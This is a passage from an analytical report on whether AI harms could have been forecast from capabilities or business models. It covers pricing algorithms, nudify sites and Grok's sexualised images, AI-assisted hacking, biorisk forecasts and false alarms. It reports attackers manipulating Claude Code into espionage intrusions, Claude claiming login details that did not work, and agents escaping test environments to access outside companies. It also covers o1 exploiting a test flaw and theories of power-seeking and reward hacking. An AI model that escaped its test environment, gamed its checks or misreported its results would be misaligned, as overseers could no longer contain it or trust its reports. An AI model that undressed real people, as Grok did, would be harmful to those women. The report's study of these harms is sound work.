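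Language models may blur this distinction. If competing shops rent the same model, it may give them similar advice even if they share no data. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) cites work by Cao and Hu showing that a shared AI model can push prices above the competitive level in this way. Fish's main experiment used the same model for both firms, but the results also held when the firms used different pricing agents.

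The provisional verdict for the shared supplier is "revenue alone". Seven years before renters sued RealPage, Ezrachi and Stucke named the harm and explained how one algorithm used by many competitors could cause it. It was already common knowledge by 2015 that software could recommend a price. Confidence in the verdict should be low, partly because the harm remains an allegation. Ezrachi and Stucke also reasoned from what the sellers would gain and said little about how the supplier would earn its money. No comparison shows that rents would have been lower if the supplier had earned its money differently, for example by working for only one landlord in each city.

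Predicting that pricing software would learn to keep prices high by itself required knowing about both business models and capabilities. The motive was obvious, but because nearly every seller gains from higher prices, it is little help in predicting where the harm will occur. The German stations all made money by selling petrol, yet margins rose only where they had local competitors. Ezrachi and Stucke also had to assume that machines would learn good strategies without human help. Their evidence in 2015 included a Google program that had taught itself to play Atari games, but it was still unknown whether such a program could learn to avoid a price war.

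## Sexualised deepfakes

A sexualised deepfake is an AI-generated image or video that shows a real person naked or in a sexual scene without their consent. The first ones came from hobbyists rather than people seeking profit. In late 2017, an anonymous Reddit user called "deepfakes" posted pornographic videos in which he had replaced the performers' faces with those of famous actresses.

Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, dates image generators to about the same year but reports that incidents surged only when "nudify" apps, which turn an ordinary photo into a fake nude, and generators of pornographic video became more widely available. Her evidence is a database of press reports, so part of the surge may be a surge in coverage. But the trade also changed, and by 2023 it had moved from custom work on niche forums to automated websites. Fortune (2023), citing the network analysis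 company Graphika, reported that these sites had 24 million visitors that September.

The existence of such a harm is much easier to predict than its scale. Suppose a million people would like to make a fake nude, but the software is so awkward that only one in 100,000 manages it. We would expect about ten makers, and the chance that nobody succeeds is about 1 in 22,000. Now suppose an app makes it easy enough for one in 100. The harm was already almost certain to exist, but the expected number of makers rises to 10,000. To predict the number of makers, a forecaster has to know how cheap and convenient the tools will become, which depends partly on whether anyone can make money from them.

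It was clear early on that the victims would be women. DeepNude, an undressing app from 2019, worked only on women's bodies because its training data contained no others, according to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026).

### What nudify sites charge and earn

In March 2026 ISD found 181 websites that turn a photo of a real person into a sexual image or video. They typically give away one to five images, then charge 10 to 50 cents an image, or $10 to $20 a month for a subscription. Together they had about 40 million visitors a month.

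The increase since 2023 may overstate the growth, because Graphika counted only 34 providers, and ISD included face-swap tools and photo editors that many people use innocently. Indicator, a publication that tracks the trade, found that ten of the top nudify sites received just over 10 million visits in October 2025, only 4% more than six months earlier.

Indicator studied 85 sites and produced what it believes is the first estimate of their total income, which Thred gives as about $36 million a year, or roughly $420,000 per site. Phone apps may earn more. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found 55 nudify apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's App Store. It estimated that they had brought in $117 million from 705 million downloads, according to People of Color in Tech's *100-Plus “Nudify” Apps Found On Apple's App Store And Google Play* (2026). Some people probably downloaded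 the apps for other purposes.

This is a good income for a small website operator but almost nothing for the large companies that supply it. Meta, by comparison, earned $36 million from its riskiest scam ads about every two days. Revenue therefore explains the suppliers' tolerance of nudify sites much less well than it explains Meta's tolerance of scams. The cost of checking customers, or inattention, is a more likely explanation. ISD found no evidence that the payment and hosting companies knew what they were supporting.

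### What happened when suppliers withdrew

The sites depend on a few large suppliers. Lakatos found that Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of the 85 sites, and 53 let users log in with a Google account. In ISD's larger sample, Cloudflare alone served 104 of 181 sites.

Payment companies have had the least success in cutting the sites off. Many sites display familiar card logos, but ISD found that the 28 it examined closely routed card payments through cryptocurrency firms, which makes the payments hard for banks to spot. One site with more than a million visitors a month accepts 12 cryptocurrencies. It also recruits "dealers" to collect customers' money through personal accounts on services such as Venmo, and advertises earnings of $1,000 to $5,000 a month for the work. At least four of the 28 sites take Telegram Stars, a currency that users of the messaging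 app can buy through Apple's and Google's app stores.

Advertising bans might not achieve much either. Meta has failed to enforce its own, and Indicator found more than 25,000 nudifier ads on its platforms in 2025. But display ads accounted for only 2.7% of visits to the ten busiest sites in ISD's sample. More than half of the visits came from people who went straight to the address, and a quarter came from unpaid search results. The sites also pay commissions to people who send them customers. One says it has paid out $2.6 million, at up to 40% of each sale, which would mean these promoters have brought it at least $6.5 million in sales.

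The app stores had more effect. ISD could still find nudify apps easily in both stores in March 2026, but by June the same searches no longer found them. This may not last. Rallies' *Apple and Google App Stores Host Nudify Apps*, a page for investors, reports that dozens of similar apps appeared within months of some removals.

Operators often run several sites, so they can lose one and carry on. ISD suggests that suppliers would have to act together and persistently, because a site that loses one host can quickly move to another.

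### Grok on X

In December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI built the image-editing tools of its chatbot Grok into X, the social network it owns. Anyone with an account could use them for free up to a daily limit, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). A user could reply to a woman's photo and ask Grok to put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the result publicly, where she and her followers could see it.

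On December 31 Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok had posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that. In the next nine it posted more than 4.4 million, about 14 times as many, as Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported for the *New York Times*. Two groups estimated how many were sexual:

| | Conger and colleagues | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
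|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 525,000, from January 1 to 7 | Random sample of 20,000, from December 29 to January 8 |
| Method | Two AI models, with some results checked by hand | AI-assisted analysis |
| What counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of anyone, including people in swimwear or underwear |
| Share | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million of 4.4 million | 3 million of 4.6 million |

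The estimates differ mainly because the second has a broader definition. Neither measures how many images depicted a real person who objected, since some users will have edited pictures of themselves or of invented people.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, also found 101 sexualised images in its sample that appeared to show children. Each sampled image represents about 230, which gives the widely quoted total of 23,000. Because the sample contained so few cases, sampling error alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. The total is a central estimate, and some of the images may not meet the legal definition of child sexual abuse material, though Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. Musk said he was not aware of any naked images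 of minors.

Even the lower total far exceeds the 43,000 videos that Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for such material, hosted at its peak in 2023. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because a video takes more work to make than an image.

### The paywall

On January 8 X limited Grok's image tools to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. According to Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin's *Washington Post* investigation, *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, critics accused the company of charging for abuse. But the change is useful evidence for forecasters because X changed only the price while the model's capabilities stayed the same.

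This isn't a clean experiment, because the outcry was at its height, which may have discouraged some users, and paying users are easier to trace. Still, it suggests that much of the demand came from people who would undress a stranger with a free tool but wouldn't pay for a subscription to do it.

The following week X blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes, but the separate Grok app continued to make such images for American users. People kept asking on X, where ISD counted more than 33,000 requests to alter women's appearance in February and 15,000 in March, although Grok seemed to have stopped complying. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit material still on the platform.

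### Why xAI and not its rivals

xAI had a commercial reason to loosen its rules. Siddiqui and colleagues interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI. They report that in 2025 Musk promoted a new measure of success, "user active seconds", and that xAI relaxed its limits on sexual material as part of a push for popularity. One worker estimated that Grok was already obeying about 90% of requests to undress someone. X's safety teams repeatedly warned management that the tools could produce illegal images of children and celebrities.

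The push seems to have worked. Average daily downloads of Grok were 72% higher from January 1 to 19 than in the same part of December, though the publicity and a new model may each explain part of the increase. Paris prosecutors told American authorities that someone may have deliberately stirred up the controversy to raise the companies' value, possibly with a planned stock market listing in mind, according to eNCA's *French prosecutors suspect Musk encouraged deepfakes row to inflate X value*. No court has ruled on this.

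OpenAI and Google also wanted growth, had capable image tools and sold subscriptions, yet the biggest AI companies typically kept strict limits on editing pictures of real people. A forecaster who looked only at capabilities or only at revenue would have expected much the same from xAI, OpenAI and Google. The important differences were in management. For most of 2025 xAI's safety team had two or three people, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens in similar roles. xAI also owned a social network where the images could be published. The gap in safeguards may be narrowing. David Evan Harris, a former Meta employee who now teaches at Berkeley, told the *Post* that other companies were loosening their guardrails as they tried to show growth.

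### What regulators did

Regulators opened cases within weeks but have been slow to finish them:

- Britain's communications regulator can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. It began investigating on January 12 and in October narrowed the case to illegal content, but it has made no finding on that, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026).
- Canada's privacy commissioner ruled in June that the deepfakes had broken privacy law and that the company's changes did not go far enough, as Karadeglija (2026), in *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*, reported.
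- French prosecutors raided X's Paris offices in February and are now pursuing charges against Musk and X, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *French prosecutors pursue charges against Elon Musk, X*.
- The European Commission's investigation was still open in early December.

Vergnolle found that X had filed three annual risk reports under the EU's Digital Services Act without assessing Grok. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". A company that assesses its own risks can leave out the product that causes them. The Commission has not yet ruled on whether X was allowed to leave out Grok.

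An EU ban on nudification systems took effect on December 2. The version EU bodies agreed in May covers systems sold for nudification and systems sold without reasonable measures to prevent it, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026). The second category matters more for a general tool like Grok, because its maker can point to its other uses.

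### Free tools

Some people make sexualised deepfakes without paying anyone. Anyone can download the image generators Stable Diffusion and Flux, run them at home and remove their safeguards. A user can then train such a model on a handful of photos to reproduce a particular person's face or body. ISD cites research that found nearly 35,000 of these customised models of real people available for download.

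On the message board 4chan, people post photos of women they know and ask others to undress them. Those who oblige earn the title "wizard", and some say they do it for the praise. Others want to humiliate the woman. One user asked for pictures of a teacher to endanger her job. A few advertise paid services, but most of this activity generates no revenue that a regulator could cut off.

Nobody can count the images that people make at home, so the commercial share of the total harm can't be measured. But nudify sites typically run on these same free models, and their customers pay to avoid installing and adjusting the software. The sites have therefore added convenience and promotion to something people could already do for free.

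### Existence and scale under the four conditions

The verdict on the existence of this harm is "neither", unless a warning from before the first videos turns up. The capability would have been enough to predict the harm, and a different revenue model would not have prevented it, because hobbyists started it and still cause it with free software. But a verdict of "capability alone" also requires such a warning, and the best-known forecast of the period, a report on malicious uses of AI, came out in February 2018, about two months too late.

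To count as a prediction, a warning about the scale of sexualised deepfakes had to appear before Graphika measured the traffic in 2023. It would have needed knowledge of both business models and capabilities. A site that sells images by the credit earns more with every extra victim, but the business works only if software can turn one ordinary photo into a convincing nude for a few cents. Grok's paywall offers some evidence for the fourth condition, that charging differently changes the outcome. If such a forecast had been made in 2020, for example, the verdict would be "both needed". Without one, the verdict is again "neither", and it is just as provisional.

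Even that forecaster would have failed to predict the Grok case. The safety teams' warnings were private and concerned the tools' capabilities rather than X's business model. Outsiders did have one public clue in June 2025, when a post showing that Grok would undress women drew more than 27 million views. But the size of the January flood depended on xAI's decision to put a free editor beneath every photo on X, which it did only that December.

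## AI-assisted hacking, biological weapons and agents that leave their test environments

Grok's images brought xAI attention and downloads, but no AI company earns a worthwhile sum from a spy who breaks into a ministry or a terrorist who tries to grow a virus. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. If every account had paid $200 a month for a full year, Anthropic would have collected about $2 million, roughly what Meta earned from its riskiest scam ads in two and a half hours. Anthropic also banned other accounts, but even ten times that sum would give it little reason to tolerate hackers. The income of AI companies alone would have given no reason to expect these harms.

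### The forecasts of 2018

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known early warning. It described how criminals, terrorists and governments might use AI to attack people. It came out in February 2018, two months too late to predict sexualised deepfakes. Its 26 authors included Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. The report covered only technology that already existed, at least in research demonstrations, or that was plausible within five years, so its forecasts ran to February 2023.

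Much of their argument was about labour costs. Suppose a fraudster can spend an hour tailoring a message to one person, and such messages fool one recipient in 20. The fraudster could instead spend a week sending 100,000 identical messages, which fool one recipient in 10,000. In a 40-hour week, the tailored messages fool two people and the identical ones fool ten. If software can tailor all 100,000 messages, they fool 5,000. Brundage and colleagues therefore expected more attackers, more attacks from each of them, and attacks on people who had not previously been worth the effort.

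Here are seven of their scenarios, with the first well-documented case of each:

| Scenario | First well-documented case | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters imitate a particular person's voice | 2019: a British energy firm paid €220,000 to callers who had copied an executive's voice | On time |
| Software writes personalised phishing messages in bulk | 2023: criminals advertised chatbots made for the purpose | Late, by months |
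| AI finds unknown flaws in real software | 2024: a Google agent found one in a widely used database program | Late |
| AI helps criminals choose victims and set ransoms | 2025: an extortionist used Claude against at least 17 organisations | Late |
| AI carries out most of a break-in | 2025: a spying campaign that used Claude | Late |
| Small groups attack with self-guiding drone swarms | None | Not yet |
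| Attackers turn self-driving cars or cleaning robots into weapons | None | Not yet |

Copying a voice takes one narrow ability, which a company was already selling in 2017, while breaking into a computer system takes many abilities that software lacked until language models learned to write code and use tools. The drone forecasts depended on hardware and on finding people willing to kill. Islamic State put explosives on hobby drones before 2018, so that part had already happened. Armies now use drones that steer themselves for part of a flight, but there is no well-documented case of a terrorist group attacking with a self-guiding swarm.

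The score "late" is slightly harsh, because Brundage and colleagues wrote that their scenarios were "not intended to be definitive forecasts" and that some might not be possible within five years. But they gave no probabilities, so a police force would not have known from the report to prepare for cloned voices before robot bombs.

Other predictions were too early. Brundage and colleagues cite a 2017 survey at a computer-security conference, in which 62% of respondents expected attackers to use AI within 12 months. The earliest case in the table is from 2019. Earlier attacks may have gone unrecognised, since it is hard to tell whether a person or a program wrote a fraudulent email.

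### AI-run attacks in 2025 and 2026

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, including government agencies, financial institutions and chemical manufacturers. According to *Anthropic AI cyberattacks* (Kozlowskyj, 2025), the attackers manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, into carrying out the intrusions with little human supervision. Anthropic blamed a group backed by the Chinese state and estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work. Only a few of the break-ins succeeded, and Claude sometimes claimed to have found login details that did not work.

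Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Martin's *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (2026) covers one of them, in which a group linked to Russia used Claude in a campaign against more than 20 government, intelligence, diplomatic and defence organisations. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) puts the hacking cases under the heading "Cheaper attacks, not new ones". If that is right, the 2018 argument about labour costs has held up better than the more exotic scenarios.

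These cases do not show how much hacking AI now causes. Martin notes that Anthropic gave no figures for the overall scale of misuse, and the company said it had chosen its most notable and novel cases, not typical ones, WDBO reported. Anthropic also sees only what happens on its own models. An attacker who downloads a free model and runs it on their own computer leaves no record with any AI company.

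Capability tests gave some warning of the 2025 campaign. That March, Anthropic reported that its models could not break into a realistic simulated network on their own. When researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave them suitable tools, the models reproduced an attack much like a known theft of personal data from a credit agency. Six months later, real attackers also combined Claude with hacking tools. The test had shown that such an attack was possible, but not who would try it or whether they could trick the model into helping.

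Tests were less useful for predicting which models attackers would use. In the September 2026 cases, the hackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious activity on its stronger Fable and Mythos models, which carry extra safeguards, though attackers may have used them without being caught. A ranking by hacking ability would have put those two models first.

### Forecasts about virology tests

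Biology is different because the feared harm, an epidemic that someone starts with the help of AI, has not happened. Researchers can only check forecasts about the steps that might lead to one.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The median estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks hard questions about experiments that have gone wrong.

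Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that o3 scored 43.8% on the test and did better than 94% of the experts.

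The experts' forecast for this capability was more than five years too late, which is a serious and dangerous error. They also thought that safeguards could remove most of the added risk. Their median estimate of the yearly risk was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. This fell to 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from bypassing their models' safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

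The epidemic forecasts will be very hard to score, because a year without such an epidemic would hardly favour one estimate over the other. The chance of avoiding one in 2028 is 99.7% if the yearly risk is 0.3%, and 98.5% if the risk is 1.5%.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

A model's high test score matters only if the model can help someone do laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The final product was a harmless virus that laboratories use routinely. Half the participants, chosen at random, could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the leading models of mid-2025 with their safety filters turned off.

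The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict them. Thirty of the 77 were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. These are the median forecasts:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
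| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

AI passed the virology test years earlier than experts had expected, yet most forecasters here expected it to help novices far more than it did. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, but largely because they overestimated the novices' own ability. They expected AI to raise the success rate by about a third, while the superforecasters expected AI to double it.

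The trial gives weak evidence even about mid-2025 models, because only five people in the internet group and four in the AI group succeeded. If the models had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (69% succeeded, against 55%), and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore makes a very large average benefit from those models unlikely, but does not rule out a smaller one.

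The trial is a poor guide to later models. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. In one task, participants had to choose pieces of DNA before joining them in the laboratory. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as asking for the right pieces, of whom only 12 finished the task, so poor laboratory skill seemed to be the obstacle. But many of the 56 had also asked for wrong pieces and then used them. Only 29 had gone into the laboratory with a workable plan, and 12 of those (41%) finished the task.

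Much of the failure therefore came before the practical work, on a problem a computer could in principle solve. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants, and that they handle badly written questions better. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents plan biological work and use software to do it, found that leading models already match or exceed experts.

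Some of the obstacle may still be physical. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because people learn to handle cells by watching someone else do it. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) object in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. However, the trial supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and nobody had to carry out the whole process from beginning to end. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

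After learning the result, the forecasters predicted that 7% of an AI group would succeed in a repeat in 2026, and 11% in a repeat in 2030. Those figures could easily be too low, because the earlier panel had badly underestimated progress on the virology test.

### Agents that reached other companies' systems

In the hacking cases, a person chose the target. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That summer, an Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the European Commission's response as the first test of the limits of the EU's AI law.

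The Commission's AI Office, which has had the power to enforce the law since August, found that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient and sent them formal requests for information (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the law covers the incidents, and that some argue it exempts research of this kind. In early December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. It could open investigations before the end of the month and eventually impose fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

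Theorists had warned of such break-ins long before any AI system could carry them out. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that, unless its designers prevent it, a sufficiently capable system will try to gain computing power and money and avoid being switched off, because doing so helps with almost any goal. For example, he expected a chess-playing robot to break into other machines and copy itself in order to play better chess.

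Critics could fairly object that Omohundro assumed a machine that plans consistently towards one goal, when no such machine existed. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, offers an explanation that assumes less. A system that learns from rewards may find ways to earn them that its designers never intended. An agent trained to finish its tasks may treat the restrictions of a test environment as one more obstacle, without wanting power or freedom.

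In September 2024, OpenAI reported that its o1 model had got past a broken hacking exercise by exploiting a fault in the test set-up. The model did no harm to outsiders, but the report showed almost two years before the Hugging Face incident that a model might not stay within the task it had been given.

### Competition and the race model

An economist might reply that the agents' abilities explain only part of what happened. The test environment also failed to contain them, and a company in a hurry has a reason to spend less time making one secure. Brundage and colleagues called the threat of such a "race to the bottom" on safety real and urgent, but treated it as outside their scope. They cited a mathematical model of such a race from *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman.

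In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a rival's at 1 − e, where e measures how much the teams dislike losing to each other.

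Take two teams that know each other's skill, and let the leader be ahead by g. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can overtake it only by dropping to just below s − g, and that gamble is worth about s − g to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e) × s. It will gamble if

s − g > (1 − e) × s, which simplifies to s > g ÷ e

The leader therefore sets its safety at g ÷ e, or at 1 if its lead is at least e. With a lead of 0.1 and e at 0.5, it chooses 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. Doubling the lead or halving e would raise its safety to 0.4. Both teams would prefer a careful race, but a team that was careful alone would risk losing.

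Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that additional teams can increase the danger, and that it tends to grow as teams learn more about their own and each other's abilities. The second result is an argument against publishing test scores, since companies can also use the scores to see how close their rivals are.

The model predicts weaker precautions but not the resulting harm. Armstrong and his co-authors have to assume that less safety means more disasters, because the mathematics does not describe what an AI does. The same equations could describe two bakeries that neglect hygiene to open first. The model suggests that competing AI companies may hurry their tests, but Omohundro's argument, or something like it, is needed to predict that an agent in a hurried test would break into another company.

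Even the effect of hurry is uncertain here. The OpenAI agent escaped during a test. A company under pressure might build a weaker test environment, but it might also skip the test, and then there would be no escape and any trouble would come after release.

Showing that competition caused the incidents would require evidence that a deadline or a rival's release had led staff to accept weaker barriers. The Commission is well placed to look for this evidence because its requests already cover security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used.

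### Verdicts on the three harms

The verdict for AI-run hacking is "capability alone". Brundage and colleagues described the harm, the likely victims and the mechanism more than seven years before Anthropic disclosed the 2025 campaign. We can be confident in this verdict because the spies would have wanted the same secrets however Anthropic charged for its AI, or if it charged nothing. Brundage and colleagues correctly predicted the direction of change but expected AI that could carry out most of a break-in about two and a half years too early. Economic reasoning helped, but it concerned what attackers pay for labour, which does not appear in an AI company's accounts.

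AI-assisted biological attacks have no verdict yet because none has occurred. If one does, the verdict will almost certainly be "capability alone" as well, because no way of charging for a chatbot would let the company that supplies it profit from an epidemic.

The verdict for agents that leave their test environments is again "capability alone", with moderate confidence. Omohundro wrote about AI systems breaking into other machines 18 years before the summer of 2026, but the agents may have acted for the simpler reason that Amodei and Olah's team described. In a rough comparison of revenue models, Anthropic sells largely to businesses and OpenAI depends much more on consumers, yet both had an agent reach outside systems that summer. The two companies compete however they charge, so even proof that haste caused the incidents would not show that anyone could have predicted them from the companies'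 revenue models.

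## How the forecasts compare, false alarms included

Each of the eight cases begins with a harm that people had documented or seriously feared, and works back to whoever predicted it. This approach finds successful warnings but misses most of the failed ones, because people rarely look for predictions of harms that never happened. A fair comparison of the two methods has to include those failures.

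### Pariser's filter bubble

The best-known failed forecast based on incentives is the filter bubble. In *Cause for Concern*, an extract from his 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*, the activist Eli Pariser argued that websites sell more ads when they match their content to each visitor. He predicted that personalised search results and news feeds would put every user in "a unique universe of information", alone and unaware of what the software had left out. He also predicted that the filters would become "harder and harder to avoid" because they raised profits.

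Pariser was right that the filters would spread, but most people did not end up isolated. In 2022 the Reuters Institute's *Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation* reviewed the research and found that search engines and social media generally lead people to slightly more varied news, the opposite of what he expected. Studies estimate that 6% to 8% of the British public are in partisan echo chambers, where people hear their own side's views and no rebuttal. The review attributes echo chambers mainly to people's own choices. In a survey of seven countries, only in the United States did more than 10% of people rely entirely on partisan news sources. In all seven, more people regularly read no online news than were in an echo chamber.

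*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments on whether partisan recommendations polarise people. Nearly 9,000 participants used an imitation of YouTube in which the researchers varied how partisan the recommendations were. The researchers detected no polarising effect from more partisan recommendations, but the exposure was brief, so the experiments can't rule out a slow effect over years.

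Pariser went wrong when he inferred what users would experience from what companies would do. Facebook controls its own feed, but not whether its users also watch the BBC. An ad-funded company also has no particular reason to hide opponents' posts, since a post can hold someone's attention by annoying them. Two of Pariser's examples of profitable personalisation were Amazon, which sells goods, and Netflix, which rented out films. If personalisation is profitable whatever a site sells, changing the revenue model would not have prevented the harm he feared.

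### Cambridge Analytica's targeting

The claims about Cambridge Analytica are harder to score. The British political consultancy obtained data that a personality quiz had gathered on tens of millions of Facebook users, and told clients it could tailor messages to voters' psychology. After newspapers exposed the practice in March 2018, many people concluded that the company had helped Donald Trump win the 2016 US election. In an essay that month, reprinted by Gulf News as *Facebook exploited user data and trust*, Tufekci wrote that a business model based on surveillance and opaque targeting "will inevitably be misused".

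The warning about privacy was right but late, because somebody had already misused the data. Ian Lucas, a former British MP, wrote in *Brexit Spin Masters Jump on Unconvincing Cambridge Analytica Conclusions* (2020) that the UK's Information Commissioner had confirmed that unlawfully obtained Facebook data was used to support Trump's campaign. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports that research on political messages targeted at particular kinds of people suggests modest effects. The claim that psychological targeting swung the election therefore looks like a false alarm, although nobody can test it directly.

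Part of the mistake was believing Cambridge Analytica's sales pitch. The consultancy made its money by convincing campaigns that its methods worked, so it had a reason to exaggerate. Critics who distrusted Facebook because of how it made money should have distrusted Cambridge Analytica for the same reason.

### GPT-2 and the 2024 elections

Forecasts based on capabilities have also produced false alarms. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early language model, but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce misleading news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

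A warning can look false because people acted on it. If OpenAI's caution had kept GPT-2 from spammers, the lack of harm would count as a success. But in August 2019 two computer science graduates published their own model of the same size, and no flood of fake articles followed. Propagandists could already hire people to write, and they still had to find readers. The forecast was more accurate for later models. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to converse with the public.

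The fears about deepfakes in the 2024 elections could be checked once the elections were over. In January 2024, the World Economic Forum's survey of experts ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, largely because of AI. AI could already produce such fakes. That same month, voters in New Hampshire received calls in a cloned version of President Biden's voice, telling them not to vote in the state's primary. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) mentions a fake video in which a US congressman endorsed military support for Taiwan's ruling party.

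But nobody has shown that a deepfake changed a national election result that year. Meta reported that AI content about politics and social issues made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during the main elections. Computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed 78 political deepfakes and found no intent to deceive in half of them. Meta has an interest in reporting a low figure, and fact-checkers miss things, but it is fair to call the forecast a false alarm about scale.

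Some attention to incentives would have improved the forecast. Rao and colleagues used a language model to classify 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about harm from AI. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up 15% of the incidents, while disinformation, surveillance and large-scale influence together made up 7%. A fraudster with a cloned voice profits from a single victim, but a propagandist usually has to change thousands of votes to affect an election.

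### Persuasion by chatbots

In October 2023 Sam Altman predicted that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. Hackenburg and colleagues have since confirmed much of this for text conversations. They had AI models and people argue for policies in online chats with members of the British public, typically for 14 minutes. The AI shifted opinion by 4.6 percentage points more than 56 elite debaters did, although the debaters, four of them world champions, had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid research. In another experiment, a conversation with AI increased donations to Save the Children more than three times as much as one with a professional fundraiser.

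The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones.

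When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders.

These experiments tested the effects of persuasive conversations already under way, while Velez and colleagues studied whether such conversations happen at all. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 people to use it for ordinary tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the topic came up naturally. Another group used a normal chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

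The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no version of the question, the shifts were about 1 and 21 percentage points. The 1-point estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

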